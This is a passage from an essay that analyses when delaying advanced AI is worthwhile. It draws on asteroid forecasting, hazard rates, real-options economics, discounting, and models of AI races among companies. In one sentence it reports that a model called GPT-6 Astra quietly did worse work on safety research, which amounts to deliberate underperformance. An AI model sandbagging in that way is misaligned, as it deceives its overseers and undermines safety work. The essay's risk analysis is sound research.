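The asteroid's path didn't change during these eight weeks. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that such estimates often rise before they fall sharply. If the places where the asteroid might be in December 2032 form a line 100 units long, and Earth covers one unit, the probability of a collision is 1 percent. Better observations shorten the line to 32 units, and if Earth is still on it, the probability rises to about 3 percent. When more observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the probability drops to almost zero.

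A rising estimate is no reason to expect further rises. A careful forecaster's possible future estimates average out to today's, so an estimate of 1 percent has at most a 2 percent chance of ever reaching 50 percent. In January, Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's centre for tracking near-Earth objects, thought the estimate could reach 4 or 5 percent before it fell.

By the end of January, the asteroid had passed the thresholds at which an international group of space agencies may start planning a mission to deflect it. The group met on 5 February and decided it was too early to recommend a mission. It planned to reconsider in late April or early May, when the asteroid would be fading from view. Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told Billings of Scientific American that further observations would probably rule out an impact.

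Waiting three months was a good decision given what the group knew at the time. The possible impact was almost eight years away, and the group expected to learn a great deal in those three months. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) also identifies many opportunities to launch a mission. The wait had a natural deadline, because after May the next chance to observe the asteroid from the ground would be in 2028, only four years before the possible impact. If the probability had still been 3 percent in May, waiting three more years without planning anything would have been hard to justify.

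The improvement also took work from at least 63 observatories and other facilities, which contributed more than 500 observations. Astronomers moved to larger and larger telescopes as the asteroid faded, and searched old images for earlier sightings (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). They missed the chance to use the Goldstone radar in California, which could have observed the asteroid only until about 29 December, before anyone realised how important it was. A larger radar at Arecibo, in Puerto Rico, would probably have ended the alarm early on, but it collapsed in 2020. So people who expect to decide later may still need to collect evidence now.

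Better measurement later made another long wait unnecessary. By June 2025, astronomers gave asteroid 2024 YR4 a 4.3 percent chance of hitting the Moon and expected no better estimate until 2028. But two researchers obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope and observed it in February 2026, as Strickland (2026) reports in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*. Their observations showed that it will miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres. The same observations rule out any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years, according to Farnocchia (2026) in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*.

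Uncertainty about the asteroid's path comes mostly from ordinary ignorance rather than chaos. Between close encounters with planets, an error in an asteroid's calculated position grows roughly in proportion to time. Measuring its orbit ten times as precisely therefore lets astronomers forecast about ten times as far ahead, whereas the same improvement extended the barge crew's forecast by less than a week. A close encounter can greatly magnify the error, so an orbit with many of them can become chaotic. When the uncertainty comes from ordinary ignorance, better measurement may be a good substitute for waiting.

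### When the passing of time is itself evidence

Sometimes people have no forecast and learn only from the fact that nothing has happened yet. Whether that tells them anything depends on the *hazard rate*, the probability per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it hasn't happened already. If *f*(*t*) is the probability density of the event at time *t* and *F*(*t*) is the probability that it has happened by then, the hazard rate is

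*h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*)/[1 − *F*(*t*)].

Khan and Stinchcombe (2015), in *The Virtues of Hesitation*, show that the passing of time is informative only if the hazard rate changes. If the rate is constant, someone who has waited ten years knows no more about what comes next than someone who has just started waiting.

They apply this to a costly precaution, such as reforming the banks before the next financial crisis. Let *C* be the cost of the precaution, *r* the yearly discount rate and *B* the net benefit of having taken it when the crisis arrives. Putting off the precaution saves *rC* a year but risks losing *B*. The best time to act is when

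*h*(*t*) = *rC*/*B*,

provided that the hazard rate is rising. If *C* is 10, *r* is 5 percent and *B* is 50, that means acting once the hazard rate reaches 1 percent a year. If the rate is constant, the choice is between acting at once and never acting. The same is true if it keeps falling, because the worst danger is then already past.

The answer reverses when people are deciding whether to adapt to a change that might not last. Hesitating then makes sense only if the chance of another change falls over time. Khan and Stinchcombe's example is amending a constitution. The campaign for women's suffrage in the United States took about 72 years to win a constitutional guarantee, and that change has endured. The country repealed Prohibition after only 14 years. If long-held opinions are likely to persist, that is a reason to make constitutions slow to amend.

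A falling hazard rate is also why quiet years are reassuring in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. People in the model don't know whether a disaster is coming, so the hazard rate from their point of view falls from 1 percent a year at the start to about 0.4 percent after 20 quiet years. If everyone knew that a disaster was coming, the hazard rate would be constant and they would learn nothing from a quiet year.

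Khan and Stinchcombe's condition applies only to what people learn just by waiting. With a constant hazard rate, a delay can still be useful if researchers study the danger in the meantime.

The hazard rate of a serious AI accident probably rises as models become more capable. That could justify putting off an expensive precaution, but only if people can introduce it quickly. Suppose the hazard rate doubles every year and the precaution takes two years to put in place. To have it ready when the rate reaches 1 percent, people would have to start when the rate was only a quarter of a percent. Nobody can measure the rate that accurately, so people who wait for the right moment could easily miss it by years.

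### Whether AI development is chaotic

No one has measured a Lyapunov exponent for AI development. AI Impacts warns that chaos is hard to prove in systems with many interacting parts, even when they look unpredictable. It also suggests that markets may be unpredictable because people look for patterns and respond to them, rather than because markets are chaotic. AI companies similarly change their plans in response to forecasts of AI progress.

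Measures of overall progress look too regular for chaos to be the main problem. METR measures the *time horizon* of AI models, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeats the earlier estimate that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in September 2026 that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

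These measurements are imprecise. Even after METR updated its method in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. But at the current rate, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress.

Forecasters have still done badly. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had guessed too low. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32 percent on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September.

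People who follow the measurements closely made the same mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher found that forecasts made in January looked much too conservative a month later. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reported that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure is still about tenfold.

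If chaos had caused these errors, some forecasts should have been much too high and others much too low. Most were too low, so a better explanation is a shared mistake about the rate of progress, which forecasters can correct. This isn't conclusive, because all the forecasts covered the same 18 months, and one unexpected burst of progress could have made almost all of them too low.

A wrong growth rate can easily be mistaken for chaos, because it also makes errors grow exponentially. Someone who expected time horizons to double every seven months, when they were really doubling every 3.6, would be wrong by a factor of two after about seven months and by a factor of ten after about two years. But halving the error in the growth rate would double the time before the forecast was wrong by either factor, whereas halving the initial error in a chaotic system would add only the time the error takes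 to double once. Forecasters can therefore expect to gain much more from studying AI trends than the barge's crew gained from better instruments.

Particular events may be much harder to predict than the trend, just as next month's weather is harder to predict than the climate. A forecast that time horizons will double by spring doesn't show whether the next model will deceive its users. GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research, which its predecessor had not done, and nobody has established why. The cause could be chaos, or something researchers don't yet understand. Developers could investigate by training several small models that differed only in tiny details of how they started. If some developed a serious fault and others didn't, developers would have good reason to think they couldn't predict such faults and had to look for them in each finished model.

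### Whether the event comes closer

A more basic problem with using chaos to argue for a pause is that a more capable AI system gets no closer while the people who would build it are waiting. A hurricane keeps approaching while officials wait, so their forecast improves. But if an AI system is a year's work away and every developer pauses for a year, it will still be a year's work away afterwards. Research during the pause may make the system easier to predict, but the passing of time alone will not bring it within the predictability horizon.

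The argument works much better for releasing a model that a developer has already trained, because the developer can test the model instead of predicting what it will be like. Such tests revealed the problems that led OpenAI to abandon the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Promising a release date before training a model would be like ordering an evacuation before a storm has formed, because the company would be deciding before it could test the model.

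The argument also applies to legislators. AI development continues while they wait, so if they put off a rule for a year, they will know more about the systems it has to cover. But like a city that takes three days to evacuate, they have to decide well in advance. If a law takes two years to pass and put into effect, and time horizons keep growing at the present rate, they will be about a hundred times longer by then. Legislators would have to write the law for systems very unlike those they can study, and accept that some of its restrictions will turn out to be unnecessary. Or they could shorten the delay by giving a regulator its powers in advance.

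Some legislators might prefer to wait until AI changes more slowly, so that a new law doesn't become obsolete at once. By Khan and Stinchcombe's reasoning, waiting makes sense only if the changes that would make a law obsolete are becoming less likely. The fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months suggests they are becoming more likely.

A slowdown has a different advantage. Suppose researchers need six months to find and correct the faults in each generation of models. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.2-fold between one round of corrections and the next, compared with about 1.8-fold if they double every seven months. Nobody knows how closely danger follows time horizons. But smaller changes between corrections should make it easier to keep up, whether or not AI development is chaotic, as long as people can still make the corrections.

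## What waiting costs and when its benefits arrive

A slowdown that gives researchers time to correct faults also delays the benefits of the next models. The running example's factor of 0.9 accounts for these losses, but it doesn't show who bears them or whether they come before or after the benefits of waiting.

People easily confuse delays that bring benefits immediately with delays that bring them only later. A firm that puts off building a factory starts to gain immediately, because it keeps its money for another year. A patient who puts off a heart operation, hoping for a more skilful surgeon, stays ill in the meantime and gains nothing until the operation. Economists' best-known rule for delay comes from decisions like the firm's, but society's decision about advanced AI is more like the patient's.

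### When the step is costly

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives an example. A factory costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever, starting now. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent the factory is worth $1,100, so building it now gains $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen gains $386.

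By waiting, the firm loses $100 in revenue. It saves about $73 in interest by paying the $800 a year later, and just under $114 by not building if the price falls. Only the $114 depends on learning anything, since the firm would save the interest even if it learned nothing.

In 1982 Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out a general rule, which Dixit and Pindyck later made famous. Suppose that a project costs *I* and that its value *V* fluctuates at random, like a share price. The firm should invest once *V* reaches

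*V** = [*B*/(*B* − 1)] × *I*,

where

*B* = 1/2 − (*r* − *y*)/σ² + √{[(*r* − *y*)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2*r*/σ²}.

Here *r* is the interest rate, and σ is the *volatility*, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in *V*. The *payout rate*, *y*, is the yearly income the finished project would bring in, as a share of its value. The firm gives up this income by waiting.

If interest and payout are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, *B* = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2. The firm should therefore wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

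| Interest rate | Payout rate | Volatility | *B* | Value needed before investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 4 percent | 20 percent | 2.00 | 2 times the cost |
| 4 percent | 4 percent | 40 percent | 1.37 | 3.7 times |
| 4 percent | 8 percent | 20 percent | 3.56 | 1.4 times |
| 8 percent | 4 percent | 20 percent | 1.56 | 2.8 times |

Volatility raises the hurdle for investing because a firm that waits can invest if the project's value rises and decline if it falls. Pindyck considers volatility of 20 or 30 percent conservative for many projects. He thinks volatility may explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for drilling rights while spending less on drilling. Oil prices had fallen but had become harder to predict, which made drilling rights more valuable and drilling right away less attractive.

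A higher payout rate lowers the hurdle because waiting costs more. For example, someone with an option to buy an apartment building collects no rent until they buy it. If waiting lost them no rent, they would never have a reason to buy. If the rent were very high, their choice would in effect be to buy now or never.

A higher interest rate raises the hurdle for investing because it makes delaying the payment more valuable. With interest at 8 percent, a payout of 4 percent and no uncertainty, the firm should still wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

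An AI company deciding whether to build a data centre faces much the same decision as the firm in the model. But the model doesn't show that society should wait until the benefits of advanced AI are twice its dangers. The firm always knows what the project is worth today, but however long it waits, it never knows what the project will be worth a year later. The safety of a particular AI system is closer to a fixed unknown that tests gradually reveal, and once they have revealed it, there is nothing more to learn by waiting. The firm also can't lose more than it spent on a bad investment, whereas a bad AI system could cause losses far larger than its development budget.

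Risk aversion also affects decisions about investment and advanced AI differently. Grasselli (2018), in *Getting real with Real Options*, finds that risk-averse investors should invest sooner if they can't insure against changes in the project's value, because in his model investing secures a known value, while waiting leaves them exposed to those changes. With advanced AI, going ahead is the larger gamble, so risk aversion is usually a reason to wait.

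### When waiting is costly

The greatest potential harm of delaying AI is that people will die whom it could have saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Superintelligent AI might prevent most of these deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

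The 62 million figure is close to an upper limit on the deaths a year's delay would cause, because it assumes that AI would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of general intelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need trials and take time to reach people. If a cure arrives in 2041 instead of 2040, the people harmed by the delay are those who die of the disease in between.

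Slower growth has a similar cost. Suppose advanced AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 5 percent a year. Delaying it by one year would leave income about 3 percent lower in every later year. The total loss would be large, though people who were already getting richer would bear most of it.

A pause can let customers and medical researchers keep using existing models. How much they lose depends partly on where the computing power for safety research comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that first puts all its computing power into safety research and later catches up with its original pace of development. In the most demanding version, customers lose everything they would have received in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the total over five years. If safety research is as productive as the paper's main scenario assumes, 7.5 months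 of it is enough, and the five-year loss falls to about 4 percent. In both cases, the loss to customers comes first, and the benefit comes when the developer builds more dangerous systems.

Other dangers also continue during a delay, and advanced AI might have reduced some of them. Natural disasters are not much of a reason to hurry, since *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of a natural catastrophe ending humanity is below one in 870,000 a year. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are much more serious risks. However, AI powerful enough to help prevent them may also make them more likely for a time, so it isn't clear how many of these dangers are reasons to hurry.

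### State hazard and step hazard

Finally, AI systems already in use may do harm while everyone waits for better ones. Whether a delay makes people safer overall depends on two kinds of danger that Nick Bostrom distinguished in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *State hazard* builds up the longer people stay in a situation, while *step hazard* comes from moving to a new one, however slowly they move. A mountaineer faces state hazard during each night spent high on the mountain and step hazard on each stretch of the climb.

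For AI, Gan defines state hazard as the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, and step hazard as the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state hazard but doesn't by itself reduce step hazard. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

To add the two together, write *H* for the total hazard over a period. The probability of a catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−*H*). Suppose that the next step has a hazard of 0.10, which means a probability of about 9.5 percent, and that the systems already in use add 0.002 a month. A year's pause adds 0.024. If people will take the step anyway, the pause makes them safer only if research during the year lowers the step's hazard from 0.10 to below 0.076, a reduction of about a quarter. (The research might also make existing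 systems and later steps safer, and then it could achieve less on this step.)

If existing systems added 0.01 a month instead, a year's pause would add 0.12. That is more than the whole hazard of the step, so no amount of research on the step could justify the pause. Even then, withdrawing the dangerous systems might be better than hurrying on to the next one. A pause is safest when it starts before the systems in use have become very dangerous, or when it restricts their use as well as the training of new ones.

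Trammell and Aschenbrenner use state hazard to argue that faster technological progress often makes humanity safer in the long run. Let *A* be the level of technology, *h*(*A*) the hazard at that level, and d*A*/d*t* the speed of progress. The total hazard is

∫ *h*(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*.

Moving through a dangerous level of technology twice as fast halves the time people spend there, and so halves the danger from it. Hurrying therefore raises the chance of reaching safe technology, unless technology never becomes safe, in which case a catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, which is another reason to grow quickly. In the 2025 version of their paper, they stress that standing still isn't safe if risky technology already exists.

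This is a good objection to slowing all technology, but a much weaker one to slowing only AI capability. It assumes that all technologies relevant to safety speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the argument fails because safety measures improve with time regardless of the pace of technology. Faster progress can then reduce a good chance of survival to zero. Alignment research that continues during a pause in capability development is such a measure. They also find that the effect of speed is ambiguous when the danger comes from taking each new technological step. If taking two risky steps at once is no more dangerous than taking them one after the other, speed doesn't change the total risk.

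So the case for waiting depends heavily on which hazard is larger. *Superintelligence* judged the state hazards of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step hazard of creating it, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*. In its 2026 reviews, METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, which suggests that the hazard of keeping similar models in use is still fairly small. If so, a pause at about that level of capability would add little danger, though companies' unreleased models may be more dangerous.

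### Whose losses count

People who agree on all these hazards may still disagree about delay, because they care about different people. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers everyone who might ever live. It calculates that if humanity could one day settle the surrounding group of galaxies, each second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, which seems like an overwhelming reason to hurry.

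Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that anyone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should care almost entirely about safety and hardly at all about speed. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. If the future could last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth on average. Lowering the risk by one point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years.

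Some people who otherwise accept this kind of reasoning think it gives far too much weight to the distant future. They argue that nobody can predict a policy's effects over millions of years, but that delaying medical progress would fairly clearly harm people alive now. They also deny that an AI takeover would be like an asteroid strike that ends civilisation, because AI systems that replaced humans might carry civilisation on, perhaps with experiences as valuable as ours. In their view, the argument for delay depends on an unstated assumption that only a human future counts.

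The benefits of hurrying are speculative too, since nobody has shown that advanced AI will cure ageing. Extinction is also more predictable in its distant effects than most events, because an extinct species stays extinct. But it is hard to predict how much a particular delay would lower the chance of extinction.

The point about AI successors is more difficult, because they might be conscious and live well, or they might feel nothing and pursue aims that nobody would value on reflection. Many people also care about humanity's survival for its own sake. Even someone who doesn't, and who can't tell which future would be better, has a reason for caution, because humans who stay in charge can still decide to hand over to AI systems later, but extinction can't be reversed.

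One can also leave future generations out altogether. On a *person-affecting* view, a choice matters only for how it affects people who exist now or will exist anyway, and failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. In 2003, Bostrom thought this view required balancing speed and safety, because present people have to live long enough to enjoy the benefits. In his 2026 paper, he adopts the view and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

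But a person-affecting view doesn't always favour speed. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. Even if advanced AI would save all of them, a year's delay can be expected to save more people now alive than it lets die if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. Researchers would need to remove about a thirteenth of the danger in that year if the chance is 10 percent, but three-quarters of it if the chance is 1 percent, which is much less plausible. Counting only present people therefore raises the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay from almost nothing to an amount that safety research could plausibly achieve or miss.

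| Whose losses count | Longest delay worth accepting to lower extinction risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years | About 10 million years |
| People alive today, if AI would end all deaths | About 16 months |
| People alive today, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | About 13 years |

People alive today don't all have the same interests either. Bostrom notes that those who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from speed than those who are young and comfortable. An 85-year-old with cancer may reasonably want to take a risk that a healthy child's parents would refuse. His comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a heart patient consents to the operation and risks only their own life.

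The people who decide may also accept more risk than the public would. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a catastrophe risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity to accept, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A company's leaders could therefore sincerely fear dying in a catastrophe and still move faster than humanity should.

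In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's recent argument and describes the case for accelerating AI in present circumstances as abhorrent. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he objects partly as one of the present people whom speed is supposed to benefit. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told another critic that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He would include it in a "moral parliament", a method of making decisions that gives weight to several ethical theories.

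That seems sensible. Someone who gives even modest weight to future generations will accept a longer delay than the interests of present people alone would justify. But it would be a mistake to decide the question on the ten million years alone and treat the deaths during a delay as negligible.

Attitudes to risk can matter as much as which people we count. Few of us would toss a coin to either double our remaining years or die at once. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who cares about human welfare and has a realistic dislike of risk. In the model, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up transformative AI altogether if the risk couldn't be eliminated. The result reverses only if wealth can keep improving people's lives without limit, because otherwise no amount of wealth can make up for a large enough chance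 of extinction.

### Discounting

Economists usually *discount* later benefits, counting them for less the further away they are. They do this partly because people might not be around to enjoy them, and partly because people will probably be richer by then and need them less. Some people also care less about what happens later just because it is later, which economists call pure time preference. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject this preference in ethics, on the grounds that a person's suffering matters just as much whenever it occurs.

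Even a little discounting greatly shortens the delay that the argument from future generations can justify. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, delaying the whole future by a year loses about 1 percent of its value, the same as one percentage point of extinction risk. The acceptable delay for reducing that risk by one percentage point therefore falls from ten million years to one. At 0.1 percent a year, it is about ten years.

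A continuing danger has the same effect, even for someone who cares about all generations equally. If humanity will always face a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, it can expect to last about a thousand years, and surviving AI is worth much less than if it could expect to last a billion. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for this reason that a high level of risk makes preventing any one catastrophe less valuable, unless most of the danger will soon be over. Bostrom's figure of ten million years therefore depends on the optimistic belief that humanity will be very safe once it gets through the present period.

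For someone who cares only about present people, discounting often has the opposite effect. Suppose that a person has exactly 40 years left to live, and that successful AI would extend this to 1,400 years of the same quality. If all years count equally, the person gains life expectancy by accepting any risk of immediate death below 97 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 40 years count as about 23 undiscounted years, and 1,400 years count as only about 33. The highest acceptable risk falls to 30 percent, because discounting removes almost all the value of most of the extra centuries but much less of the value of the next few decades, which a catastrophe would take away.

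Bostrom finds that discounting the future makes the best launch date for AI later if AI mainly makes life longer, but earlier if it also improves the quality of life enough. An impatient person wants that improvement soon. Whether discounting favors delaying AI therefore depends on which of these benefits we expect.

### Bias towards the present

People who discount the future at a constant rate don't change their plans merely because time has passed. But many people give extra weight to immediate outcomes, which can lead them to abandon a delay they had thought worthwhile.

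Suppose that waiting a month to release a model means losing benefits worth 10 this month and gaining safety worth 15 the next. A developer without this bias waits. A biased developer, who counts everything after the present month at 60 percent of its value, compares a loss of 10 with a gain of 9 and releases the model now. But if the biased developer considers in January whether to wait in June, both the loss and the gain are in the future, so they count as 6 and 9. The developer plans to hold the model back, then releases it when June comes.

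The same bias makes people act too late when the cost of acting comes before the benefit. If building a factory costs 10 this month and brings in 15 the next, the biased owner plans to build it next month instead, then puts it off again when that month comes. Whether impatient people act too soon or too late therefore depends on whether the immediate cost comes from waiting or from acting.

Releasing an AI model brings in customers and revenue quickly, while the benefit of more testing comes later and may be invisible, because nobody can point to a catastrophe that didn't happen. The people an earlier medicine would have saved are also hard to identify, so the bias can favor caution too. Developers can guard against this bias by fixing the length of a testing period before they train a model, when the lost revenue is still distant. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be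 more useful as a rule agreed in advance than as a choice each company makes when its model is ready to sell.

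## Whether waiting works when rivals keep going

A company that holds a model back for testing may lose customers to rivals that don't. The rivals can also make waiting less safe. Suppose that in the running example a less careful rival may take the step while the chooser waits. The rival's step has a 0.6 probability of gaining 100 and a 0.4 probability of losing 150, and everyone shares the result. To the chooser it is worth

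0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0.

Acting now is still worth 25. Waiting for perfect information is worth 63 if the rival holds off and 0 if it doesn't. If *z* is the chance that the rival moves first, waiting is better when

63(1 − *z*) > 25,

which means when *z* is below about 60 percent. So the chooser can afford to wait even if the rival is slightly more likely than not to move first.

That limit depends heavily on the quality of the information and on what the rival's step would do. The table assumes that the rival moves at the end of the wait, so the results of that move count 0.9 times as much as they would today.

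| The rival | Value of its step to the chooser | Highest *z* at which to wait for perfect information | Highest *z* at which to wait for the 80 percent signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is as careful as the chooser and shares the gains | 22.5 | 94 percent | 87 percent |
| Is less careful but shares the gains | 0 | 60 percent | 41 percent |
| Is less careful and keeps all the gains | −54 | 32 percent | 18 percent |

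All of these figures assume that going first stops the rival. That is doubtful in AI, where companies usually keep developing their own models after a competitor releases a more capable one. If the rival will take its step anyway, going first leaves the rival's 0.4 chance of disaster in place and adds the chooser's own 0.3 chance before it. Someone who says "if we don't build it, they will" needs to explain how building it first would stop them, or at least protect people from what they build.

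Two companies may also each believe they are the more careful one. If each puts its own chance of a safe result at 0.7 and the other's at 0.6, and expects the other to hurry, both will hurry, though at least one is wrong about the chances. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a similar situation, the "Saviour's Trap", in which players have different beliefs about safety.

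### Hurrying to be first and waiting to be second

The chance that a rival moves first depends on what the rival expects the chooser to do. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Waiting makes adoption cheaper, but the firm that adopts first earns more for a while.

Some invented numbers show what happens. Going first in month *t* is worth 10*t* − *t*²/2, which reaches its maximum of 50 in month 10. Going second is worth 30. A firm that was sure of going first would wait until month 10. But its rival would rather go first in month 9, for 49.5, than go second, so the firm has to plan on month 8, and so on. This stops only when going first is worth no more than going second:

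10*t* − *t*²/2 = 30, so *t* ≈ 3.7.

One firm adopts in month 3.7, and both end up with 30. The fear of being second has destroyed the whole value of waiting.

Rivals can still choose to wait when moving first brings little advantage before the other responds. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Helen Weeds (2002) modelled two firms that could start research towards the same patent. The patent's value fluctuates, and the firm that starts first may not succeed first. In some cases the firms still rush, but in others both wait even longer than they would if they planned together, because each knows that starting would set off a patent race.

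Firms may also wait too long when they can learn from each other. Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale showed this in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994), where a firm that invests reveals something about how good the investment is. The running example shows a similar effect if each of two firms can take its own step and bears only its own loss, and the steps are either both good or both bad. A firm that waits while the other moves learns whether its own step is good, which is worth 63. If neither moves, both face the same choice a period later, which is worth 22.5.

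If one firm were sure to move, the other would wait, and if one were sure to wait, the other would move. When both follow the same strategy, each must therefore move with a probability *q* that makes the other indifferent:

63*q* + 22.5(1 − *q*) = 25, so *q* ≈ 0.06.

On average, more than seven periods pass before either firm moves, and each firm's expected value is 25, no better than it would get by acting at once. If they tossed a coin to decide who went first, each could expect 44.

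Whether rivals rush or wait depends largely on whether it is better to be first or second. A hospital considering an AI tool can learn from another hospital's mistakes, so hospitals may wait for each other. A company that sells the most capable models usually wants to be first. Nobody benefits from going second if the first system causes a catastrophe that kills everyone.

### Models of an AI race

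Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) presents an early formal model of such a race. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows the team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

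Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which makes winning worth about *s* − *d*. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore win without a challenge as long as

*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

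The leader picks the highest safety level that passes this test. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), that level is only 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60 percent. At *e* = 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger increases as teams know more about their own and others' capabilities.

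*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, adds market structure to this kind of one-off choice. In their model, the industry divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. According to Gan's summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find that splitting the industry among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

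In Gan's own model, a company's computing power does not depend on how many rivals it has. The companies start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and develop it until it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them, and a company that gets there earlier is more likely to win the market.

| Who sets the pace | Months of development | Probability of catastrophe |
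|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 27.7 | 53 percent |
| Three racing companies | 18 | 75 percent |
| Four or five racing companies | 14.6 | 81 percent |
| A common rule for three companies | 69 | 6 percent |
| A common rule that may add at most a year | 30 | 47 percent |

Under a common rule, a company in the model accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. When three companies race, each requires a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Half a point of the difference arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates. The other 7.5 points come from competition for the market.

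The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing companies would match that pace. The results are therefore not forecasts, and the importance of the contest is partly assumed. Even so, in the last two rows, a common rule limited to one year removes much less of the danger than one without a limit.

Real companies can also watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each develop their own technology until they decide to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it disappears once both stop.

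If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the hazard exceeds the percentage gain in profit from continuing alone. Past that point, a firm left developing alone would choose to stop, so its rival can safely stop first. For example, if another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 2 percent but the hazard is 3 percent a month, both firms will already have stopped.

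If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may race forever, and disaster is then certain. In a version of the model where firms also doubt that their rivals are rational, racing forever is the only equilibrium if trust is too low. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the firms pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and there is danger only when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. Suppose that each firm's profits grow at rate *a* when both race, and at rate *ga* when both keep pace with safety. With a constant hazard, both firms do better by keeping pace if the hazard of racing is above

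(1 − *g*)*a*.

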